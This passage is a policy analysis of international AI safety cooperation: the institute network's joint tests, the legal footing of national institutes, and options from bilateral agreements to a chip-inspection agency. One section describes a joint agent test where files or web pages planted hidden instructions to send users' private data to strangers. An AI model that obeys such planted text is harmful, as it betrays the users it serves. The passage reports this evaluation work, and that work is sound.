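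These differences are a reason to use more than one channel and to choose each to fit its subject. On sensitive subjects, rivals can run separate national systems that share only a signal format or a test method, so neither has to trust the other with its technology. Open research suits a non-governmental institute with a replacement sponsor in each country. Government agreements are still needed for access to ships, patients and state laboratories, but they should let existing projects finish if the agreement expires. In 1982 such a provision would have saved many of the joint studies that the two governments had already paid for.

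## Judging an arrangement: the international network of AI safety institutes

The network of AI institutes is built rather like the satellite rescue service. Each member pays for its own institute, and the members mainly share a method. Leaders proposed the network at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Since then, Canada and Japan have changed prime minister, and Britain, the United States and South Korea have each elected a leader from a rival party. All five countries were still members in July 2026.

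### From Seoul in 2024 to Seoul in 2026

In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), leaders of ten countries and the European Union expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network". They said this "may include" sharing information about models and creating tests together. CSIS, a Washington think tank, noted in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) that Germany and Italy signed the statement but were not among the network's initial members. Kenya became a member without having signed. Before the network's first meeting, IAPS, another think tank, observed in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) that many fundamental aspects of the network still seemed undecided.

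The members launched the network in San Francisco in November 2024, two weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election, and the American institute became its first chair. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) called itself "a forum" for technical expertise. Its four priorities were research, testing, shared approaches to interpreting tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. The statement does not require members to take part, and it does not mention a secretariat or a common budget.

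In February 2025 Britain's Labour government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that the government left bias, discrimination and broader social harms out of the institute's scope. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told it to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. NIST later also removed "safety" from the name of its AI consortium of outside organisations and turned the group towards innovation and adoption.

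The network's directors met in Vancouver in July 2025 and again in San Diego that December. There the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK government announced that Britain would act as its coordinator. Members published a list of agreed principles and open questions in February 2026. In July they met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice document.

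### What the members do together

The members have published three joint tests. The November 2024 pilot tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download, on academic knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that American experts ran the language part in 14 languages and found that the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

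In the next test, in February 2025, members examined whether two downloadable models refused harmful requests equally well in ten languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts, Singapore's institute ran them, another AI model scored the answers, and people who knew the languages checked the scores. The automatic scores differed from the human reviewers' scores more than 5 per cent of the time in six of the ten languages, and nearly 19 per cent of the time in Japanese. An institute that relied on automatic scoring alone could therefore badly misjudge a model in some of the languages its citizens use. Britain led a separate part of the exercise on cybersecurity.

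The largest test, in July 2025, concerned AI agents, which plan a task and use software tools to carry it out. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. This part began with 158 tasks in English, most from public collections, and members translated them into eight other languages. Each agent received a task and a choice of simulated tools. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, and the agent passed only if it refused outright. In others the user's request was innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's private data to a stranger. The agent then passed only if it did not carry out the hidden instruction and did not refuse the user's request. Two other AI models and human annotators judged the full record of each agent's actions.

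Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that the better agent passed 33 to 57 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other passed 14 to 35 per cent. These rates reflect competence as well as caution, because some technical failures also counted as failing, and in English the agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks. The AI judges disagreed with the human annotators on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks and were usually more lenient. They did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

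Britain led the cybersecurity part. Its institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia's team tested two open models on the same two sets of hacking puzzles, changing one setting at a time. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process and produce on each attempt brought almost no extra successes. More randomness in the answers made one model worse but did not affect the other. The British institute's summary and the full report disagree about which model got worse. The agents also ran into faults in the test environment in 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, so the scores probably understate what they could do.

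Models have improved so much since then that these scores are only of historical interest, but the lessons about method are still useful. If two governments test the same model with different settings, or one has a faulty test environment, they may reach different conclusions about how dangerous the model is and blame each other for the difference.

Since July 2025 the members have mostly written guidance. The principles they agreed in San Diego, as Britain's AI Security Institute describes them in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, are fairly basic. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe the method well enough for others to repeat it, and give estimates of uncertainty. The document from Seoul gives more detail on choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable, finding and fixing errors, and getting a model's best performance.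 Individual members also published papers on questions the group had left open, according to the British institute. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should share as much as possible but withhold hazardous details, such as test questions about biological weapons. France's institute advised evaluators with little time or money to ask first which decision the results would inform, and to start with light tests.

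### How far the United States took part

Rost writes that the network "has frayed as the United States withdrew from joint testing commitments" and that its coordinating role is increasingly nominal. Yet every membership list since the launch includes the United States. Looking at what American officials did at each stage helps to compare the two accounts. Adan and colleagues used the published reports to code what each of the ten members did in each joint test, and the members' own announcements cover the meetings.

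| Stage | What the United States did |
|---|---|
| Seoul statement, May 2024 | Signed; its commerce secretary announced the network |
| Launch and pilot test, November 2024 | Hosted the meeting, became chair and co-led the test |
| Multilingual and cybersecurity test, February 2025 | At most commented on the cybersecurity analysis; no credited authors |
| Vancouver meeting, July 2025 | Sent a representative |
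| Agent test, July 2025 | Took no part, although the test used American code |
| San Diego meeting, December 2025 | Hosted |
| Agreed principles, February 2026 | Published them and described itself as a member |
| Seoul meeting and guidance, July 2026 | Listed as a member; the guidance builds on an American document |

Rost is right that the United States stopped taking part in joint tests, but "commitments" is too strong, because neither founding document commits anyone to testing. The mission statement contains only a plan to work towards common practices, which "may include" joint exercises. The timing also makes it hard to attribute all of the change to President Trump. The multilingual results came out on 10 February 2025, three weeks after he took office, so members must have done much of the work while Joe Biden was still president. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM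 Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), lists no American participants. Adan and colleagues found some sign of American comment on the cybersecurity analysis but rate the evidence for it as low. The American role therefore probably began to shrink before the new administration had settled its AI policy.

Attendance at the Vancouver meeting did not reflect who had worked on the agent test. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists the United States among those represented there, but not Kenya. Yet Kenya's institute had written ten new fraud tasks for the test and translated the whole set into Kiswahili, while the Americans had done nothing for it directly. Someone who judged the network by its meetings would have wrongly ranked the United States above Kenya.

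American influence on the guidance was greater. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST noted that the agreed principles reflected much of CAISI's existing work. The Seoul document builds on NIST's guide to automated testing. This influence also fits NIST's stated aim in taking part, to promote practices that "reflect American values" and to "counter authoritarian influence". NIST published this five weeks after President Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international bodies. Officials evidently found it easier to keep a technical programme they could describe as spreading American methods than one they would have had to defend as a contribution to global safety.

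The joint tests continued at first without the United States, which had chaired the network's launch. By Adan and colleagues' estimates, the number of credited authors grew by half, from about 46 on the multilingual report to 70 on the report on agents, none of whom were American.

More worryingly, members published three joint tests in the eight months to July 2025, but Adan and colleagues found no further published exercise in the sixteen months after that. Measured against the network's own record, as Gray recommends, this is a warning, though it may be only a lull. Joint tests of agents take longer to prepare than tests of chatbots, and members may have run exercises that they did not publish. UK AISI also says that the members will work on agents next. But members ran their largest test without the United States, so its absence alone cannot explain why the published tests stopped.

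### What the national institutes rest on

The network has no staff or equipment of its own, so it can only do what its members' institutes are able and willing to do. The institutes' legal foundations differ a good deal.

| Body | What it rests on | What one new leader could do without the legislature |
|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | An office inside NIST, with no founding statute of its own | Rename, redirect or close it |
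| UK AI Security Institute | A ministerial decision; it is a directorate of the science ministry | Rename, redirect or close it |
| EU AI Office | A decision of the European Commission, with duties under the AI Act | Reorganise the office, but not cancel the duties |
| South Korean institute | A framework law on AI that lets the science minister run an institute; a state research centre hosts it | Stop using the power |
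| Japanese institute | A government decision; it sits inside a public agency for information technology | Reorganise or shrink it |

The British and American bodies do the most testing but have the weakest legal protection. Both governments renamed their institutes without passing a new law. Rost counts two shifts in the British institute's mandate in its first 15 months. South Korea's law gives some protection, but it permits an institute and does not require one. The European office is the hardest to close, since the EU's member governments and parliament would have to change the AI Act to remove its tasks.

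Staff and money are harder to compare. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of leading AI companies. They can easily find other work, so a minister might be able to weaken the institute just by making it a dull place to work. None of these foundations protects testers nearly as well as IAEA inspectors are protected, since an inspector's own government cannot dismiss them. Australia has spread its expertise more widely. Its contributors to the agent test came from a national research agency, a university institute and two outside organisations, and they would keep most of their knowledge if the ministry lost interest.

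The largest practical difference between the institutes is how they get access to companies' models. In the United States, companies cooperate voluntarily, and CAISI has signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By the time it signed them, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. Developers often give CAISI versions with fewer safeguards, which lets testers see capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise block. CDO Magazine adds that the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

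Britain's institute also depends on the goodwill of both the AI companies and the US government. In September 2026 the White House asked American AI companies to withhold new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The episode showed that one member of the network could interrupt the core work of the member that coordinates it. Neither of the network's founding documents contains anything that would help a member in that position. Britain had no legal recourse either, because none of its laws obliges companies to hand over their models.

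The EU is in a stronger position because, since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself and fine companies that do not cooperate. If a company received a similar request from Washington about the European office, it would have to weigh that request against a legal duty. But the Commission's power mainly covers models on the European market, so it would help less with models not yet released.

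### The network feature by feature

The network's legal basis is extremely weak. A government can leave by no longer taking part, and neither founding document provides for notice, review or consequences if it does. But this weakness also meant that the Trump administration had very little to object to. There was no treaty to withdraw from and there were no dues to stop paying, and American officials could drop the joint tests while keeping their seat. A future president could send experts to the next test without anyone's approval, as with the climate panel.

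The lack of a secretariat has done more harm. The American institute chaired the network at the launch, and Britain became coordinator about a year later. Its AI Security Institute describes this as its role "in 2026", which leaves open who will coordinate afterwards. Whichever government has the job can neglect it, and nobody else is employed to notice that sixteen months have passed without a published test. A secretariat of even three or four people could keep the test data and scoring tools, propose a date for the next exercise and check joint reports before publication.

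The same weakness affects the staff. Singapore and Britain led parts of all three exercises, while the United States and Japan each led part of one. In every exercise, the leading institutes also ran the main tests, so their staff know which translations caused trouble and why the scoring instructions changed halfway through. If a new British government lost interest, the network would lose its coordinator and one of the only two institutes that have helped lead every exercise. Singapore is less likely to change course because the same party has governed since 1959, but two institutes are few for a network of ten members to depend on.

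Shared software reduces this risk. Britain's institute has published Inspect, its system for running tests, and several other national institutes use it. The agent test used a publicly available American version of a hacking benchmark, so the American work was useful even though no American took part. Such software can outlast the government that paid for it, as Rost also points out about Inspect, but somebody has to keep updating it as models change.

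Money has been less of a problem than it might have been, because the members share few expenses. At the launch, governments and foundations promised more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, according to a fact sheet from NIST (2024), but this did not give the network a budget. About a third of the total, $3.8 million, was to come from USAID, the American aid agency, which the Trump administration dismantled in 2025. The total counts only the first year of longer pledges. It therefore includes $1.8 million from South Korea, which promised that amount every year for four years, or $7.2 million, more than USAID's share. As with the rescue satellites, a member that leaves creates no deficit for the others, but nobody has money set aside to take over its work.

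The institutes that run the tests mostly control the findings. Nothing in the published reports suggests that governments negotiate them line by line, and the joint reports came out much faster than a climate assessment. But members who only translate and check answers have less say over what counts as a failure. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, but Singapore's ran and scored them with its own tools. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya or Canada had run a model in any of the three exercises. They caution that the reports may leave out some roles, and that members may have chosen theirs. Still, an institute that has never run the tests could not easily continue them if the institutes leading them stopped. To make the testing more durable, it would be worth losing some speed to let Kenya or Canada lead part of the next exercise.

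The technical exchange between members is the network's most important feature and the hardest to judge, because the kind of work they do together has changed. In 2024 and 2025, members exchanged prompts, translations, code and results. Since then, the published record has shown mainly meetings and guidance. These are useful, but members can write guidance together without learning whether their tests give the same answer.

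The joint tests have also avoided the most dangerous models. Most of the models tested were open ones that anyone can download, so no company or government could stop the exercises by withdrawing access. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that by July 2026 the US government was deciding which NATO allies could use the models with the greatest hacking ability. If the members test only what they can all obtain, they will keep agreeing on methods while only one or two governments examine the most dangerous systems.

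### Whether dropping "safety" saved the work or gave it up

Supporters of the renaming can say that it protected technical work from a political argument. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* interprets it as a longer-term emphasis on rigorous and comparable tests. American testing continued after the American institute dropped "safety" from its name. A taskforce of US agencies that tests models for national security threats began under Biden in November 2024, and by May 2026 it included more than ten agencies, according to NIST. Officials might have lost a "safety" programme, but they kept one on "standards and innovation" that examined many of the same dangers.

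The early tests also support this reading. The pilot, which members ran under the old name, measured models' academic knowledge and their tendency to invent answers, and had little to do with catastrophic risks. Members said from the start that they mainly wanted to learn how to test, so "measurement, evaluation and science" fairly describes what they had already been doing.

Critics can answer that staff and ministers learn what an organisation is for from its name. The network's founding mission was to help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI and to suggest ways of reducing them. In 2024 members also agreed on six principles for assessing those risks. By early 2026 members and the companies they met listed as an open question whether evaluations should use "risk models", which are accounts of how the thing being measured could lead to harm. The question is reasonable,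 because some tests only measure general performance. But if the network measured performance without asking what harm could follow, it would give up a large part of its original purpose.

The growth of American testing can also count against the renaming, because it suggests that the United States remained strongly interested in testing but lost interest in doing it jointly. If so, the new name preserved American work and membership but did much less for cooperation.

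The dates don't fit a simple version of either account. Members published their largest test, on fraud, leaks and hacking, in July 2025, after both the British and the American institutes had dropped "safety" from their names. The gap in joint testing began that month, five months before the network changed its name. Something else may have mattered more than the name changes, perhaps a shortage of staff or disagreement about what to test next.

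The next joint test should help show whether the safety work has survived under a duller name. If it has, members will probably test agents for something harmful, such as hacking or fraud, as they did in 2025. A test of general performance or business uses would suggest that it has not. It also matters whether American staff run part of the test. Attendance at another meeting would provide almost no new evidence.

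Outsiders could learn as much from what members do with their national results. Under the mission statement, members were expected to share findings from domestic evaluations, and CAISI has more than 40 of these evaluations. Much of the content has to stay secret, but each institute could publish how many evaluations it had shared with other members in the past year and how many it had received. A rise in these numbers after 2025 would be good evidence that the quieter name had protected a real exchange. If CAISI's numbers were close to zero, the United States' membership would be mainly formal.

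The last criterion is whether any government acts on the results. The guidance so far explains how to measure a model well and leaves each government to decide which results are serious. That division probably helps the tests survive a change of leader, as it did in influenza work. But if after several more years the members still haven't agreed on when a result is serious, and no regulator has used their findings in a decision, the critics will have been right about the purpose, even if the tests are excellent.

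## Options for making AI safety cooperation harder to undo

The institute network has kept its members partly because it requires little of them. A firmer arrangement would protect more of the work, but it would take longer to agree and give a hostile leader more to object to. The table compares six options. Its estimates of time and survival are judgements based on the older organisations, since nearly all the AI arrangements are too new to have a record.

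| Option | Who must agree | Time needed | Change it would probably survive | Change it would probably not survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two institutes | Two ministers or agency heads | Weeks or months | A new leader in either country who is mildly interested | A hostile government in either country |
| Secretariat for the AI summits | A core group of summit countries | One to two years | A summit host that neglects the job | Loss of the country that houses or pays the staff |
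| Scientific assessments | Sponsoring governments, or a UN majority | Two already exist | Loss of American support | Loss of the main sponsor or of UN funding |
| Declaration | The leaders who sign | Months | A change of leader outside the group | A signatory that stops caring |
| US-China dialogue | Two presidents | Announced, with details still open | A change of leader in any other country | A new American president who drops it, or a serious trade dispute |
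| Inspection agency | Many governments and legislatures, including those that control chip exports | Years or decades | A hostile leader in an ordinary member state | American refusal to take part |

### Agreements between two institutes

Britain and Canada announced a partnership on the science of AI safety in May 2024, when Rishi Sunak and Justin Trudeau were prime ministers. The governments of Andy Burnham and Mark Carney renewed it in October 2026, so it has outlasted a change of prime minister in both countries and a change of ruling party in Britain. That was a fairly mild test, because none of these leaders opposed the work.

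According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments will regularly exchange information on AI capabilities, emerging risks and test methods. They will also work on compatible security standards and share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their long-standing intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. But they are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated tests, which would do the most to spread the testers' knowledge between the two institutes. The announcement mentions no budget or notice period.

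The British and Canadian institutes could do much to protect their partnership themselves. If each always had two people on loan to the other, with terms ending in different years, a new minister would inherit a working exchange and would have to recall staff to stop it. The partnership can't guarantee access to American models, however. When the White House interrupted British testing in September 2026, Britain's agreement with Canada gave it no other way to obtain them.

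### A secretariat for the summits

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and moved to Seoul and then Paris. They have had no permanent staff, so each has depended on how well the host government could organise it. A memo written before the Paris summit, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), warned that later hosts might know less about advanced AI than the first ones did.

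Velasco and colleagues compared three kinds of secretariat. In the lightest, the host does the work with a small group of helpers. In the most formal, an international organisation houses an office that is independent of the host. They recommend a hybrid, in which a small core team stays on from one summit to the next and each host adds its own people. The previous, current and next hosts would also plan together, and members would choose each host two years ahead.

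If each of three host governments has a one-in-five chance of neglecting the work at any given time, and these chances are independent, all three will neglect it at once only 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). The real protection is smaller, because governments often lose interest in a subject together, and each host would keep the final say over its own summit's results.

The team would be harder to close if it also kept the institute network's test data and scoring tools. The memo recommends only regular contact between the summits and the network, but sharing staff would cost little more. At least three governments should pay for the team, so that none can end it alone.

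### Scientific assessments

Two international bodies now assess the evidence on AI. One writes the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley Park. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads the work, and the British government provides the secretariat. The report reviews what advanced AI can do, what risks it creates and how developers can reduce them, but does not recommend policies. The United States supported the first full edition in January 2025 but declined to endorse the second in February 2026.

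The UN General Assembly created the second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and report every year. The United States voted against their appointment in February 2026, but the Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2. The resolution that created the panel also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular meeting open to all governments. In Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres says the panel's role is to give all countries the same evidence to work from.

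The two bodies are vulnerable to different things, so it would be a mistake to merge them to avoid duplication. A new British government could end its support for the Safety Report without asking anyone, though another sponsor might take over. No single government can abolish the UN panel, but the panel depends on the UN, which is short of money. The American objections did not stop either body, and a later president could support both again without a vote in Congress.

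Neither body can replace the institutes, because the two bodies' experts mostly assess evidence that others have produced. If governments stop testing models or stop publishing the results, those experts will have less evidence to assess.

### The Paris declaration and the call for a UN framework

On 9 November 2026 the leaders of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone signed a declaration in Paris with the heads of nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Neither the United States nor China signed.

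The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in full, contains three main commitments. The signatories will build a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks. They accept responsibility according to their role, which for developers includes being able to shut down models under their control, even during training. They will also share information about serious incidents, but they agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with this.

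The signatories' most useful promise is to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for material such as test results and benchmarking tools. If they build it, and several institutes keep copies, the contents will remain available whoever governs. So far this is only a promise, and the declaration contains no deadline, budget or secretariat. It also does not say who will run the repository. France elects a president in spring 2027, and Emmanuel Macron cannot stand again, so the declaration's host country may soon have a leader with no stake in it.

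Two weeks after the Paris meeting, at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a global framework with credible and independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). According to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), they could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. The next day he told the Security Council that governments should use the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue to build this cooperation.

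The UN Secretary-General's call for the world to agree on AI oversight created no obligation and no new body. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will be in office for almost all of the year he proposed. Grenada Chronicle's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026) notes that he became more outspoken about AI near the end of his term. The panel and the Global Dialogue depend less on him because the General Assembly created them.

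### The dialogue between the United States and China

The United States and China have already lost one official channel on AI to a change of American government. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes the loss of the channel mainly to how it was staffed. The Americans in charge were a senior director at the National Security Council and an acting special envoy at the State Department. People in such posts usually leave with the president they serve, and the envoy's position disappeared too.

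Chinese and American officials began a new dialogue on AI during trade negotiations in September 2026, according to the Chinese commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents, but kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

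Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Washington. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) observed that their summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

China confirmed the dialogue and said another would follow in November. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, by the middle of that month, neither government had announced who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should follow an alert. Without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should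 be involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

The two governments have publicly agreed to keep talking and to set up a channel. Anything beyond that depends heavily on a few people. Bessent led the American side of the September talks and said that Trump had directed the dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Holding the first session as part of the trade talks was convenient, but it exposes the dialogue to tariff disputes. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think that new American chip controls and an unfinished tariff deal will test the wider relationship.

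The incident channel is more likely to outlast both presidents if career officials run it. They could agree on a short list of incidents to report and test the channel every month, so that a new administration would find it in routine use. Unofficial talks are a partial backup, since scholars can keep ideas and contacts alive but cannot issue an official warning. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) reports that Brookings' own dialogue with Tsinghua University continued through periods of tension because both sides had an interest in it, despite distrusting each other.

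### An agency with powers of inspection

The most ambitious option copies nuclear institutions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would grow out of the institute network and the summits. Members would first run joint evaluations and agree on safeguards. The agency would then monitor whether countries followed them and eventually try out inspections of data centres. Under a second agreement, only countries that met its standards could import the most advanced AI chips.

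The inspections could work without revealing what a company is computing. An auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. If a company secretly uses 5 per cent of the chips in a data centre, an auditor who challenges 100 chips at random has about a 0.6 per cent chance (0.95^100) of missing all the secret ones. This works only for chips the auditor knows about, so the plan starts with a registry.

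Access to chips gives governments a reason to join an agreement and to stay in it, which most AI arrangements lack. At many steps in the chip supply chain only one to three companies can do the work, whereas each item on the list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But this leverage may not last. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the American chips they were allowed to buy because they were building their own, though he thought they were many years behind. Belfield also accepts that the case weakens if developers no longer need such large concentrations of computing power.

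He expects the institutions to take years or decades to build. Nuclear inspections took that long, becoming mandatory for most countries only 14 years after the IAEA's statute opened for signature. Once in place, an AI agency could survive a hostile leader in most member states, but it could hardly survive without the United States, which is home to many of the leading developers and controls exports of AI chips.

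### Whether to build binding institutions now

Supporters of binding rules can argue that loose arrangements fail quietly. The network stopped publishing joint tests without announcing that it would, and the Geneva channel disappeared in a transition. British testers lost access to American models because no law entitled them to it. In Iran, by contrast, inspections outlasted the American exit from the nuclear deal because they rested on separate agreements. Supporters can also argue that delay would make binding rules harder to agree on. Chips are still scarce enough to make membership attractive, and a government that falls behind or pulls ahead may later have less reason to accept inspection.

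The first argument for loose arrangements is that the United States is more likely to take part in them than in a treaty. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. A treaty without the United States would not bind most of the companies it was meant to control, and negotiating it could use up the time of the few officials who understand the tests. His administration has stayed in the institute network, which puts no duties on the United States.

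The other main reason to keep arrangements loose is that AI changes quickly. In September 2024, Belfield expected serious government testing to begin with models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, which companies have since replaced. A treaty that fixed its thresholds or test methods then would already need rewriting, and under a consensus rule one government could block the revision.

The argument from speed is much easier to answer than the argument about participation. Replaceable annexes can keep testing methods up to date while the duty to test stays binding. A standing duty may even suit a fast-changing field better, because testers would not have to negotiate access to each new model. But no annex would bring in an American president who rejects the whole idea, so a global inspection agency is not achievable for now.

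Willing governments could still sign binding agreements to share results, lend staff and give notice before they stop cooperating. None of this requires American consent, but they would have to draft the agreements carefully, because the US government has already shown that it can interrupt their access to models.

### How loose cooperation could become firmer

Britain and Canada could start with one coordinated test in the first half of 2027 and invite France and Japan, which belong to the institute network and signed the Paris declaration. Agency heads can approve the test without a treaty. It would show whether the partners can still work together, and its results could be the first entries in the Paris repository.

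Next, several governments would hire a secretariat of three or four people to run the repository and propose later tests. Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham has promised to make AI central to it, so he could use the presidency to raise money for the secretariat. The secretariat should be based in another country because Britain already coordinates the network.

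If the group completes two joint tests within a year, its members could make their practices binding in a 2028 agreement. The agreement would require members to share non-sensitive results and to give a year's notice before withdrawing data or staff. Other governments could join the data exchange after signing but before ratifying, as they can in the test-ban commission. This would let the United States and China join gradually. By the time a new American president takes office in January 2029, the group would have results to offer, and the two powers' incident channel could have been in routine use for two years.

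Volunteer countries could meanwhile try out inspections of their own data centres. They would learn which methods work, but a full agency would still have to wait for the governments that control the chips and the leading developers.

This sequence relies too much on Britain, which coordinates the network, supports the Safety Report, signed the Paris declaration and will lead the G20. One hostile British government could therefore damage several arrangements at once. Leaders could also use each step as an excuse to skip the next, since they get most of the political credit for announcing a declaration and very little for funding a secretariat.

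Timing is the hardest problem. Even if every step succeeded, nobody would have the right to inspect an American or Chinese data centre before 2029, and AI may become much more dangerous before then. A serious AI accident could make governments willing to accept stronger rules, as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme did for nuclear inspection. That willingness might last only a few months, so the secretariat should keep a draft inspection agreement ready and update it after each trial.
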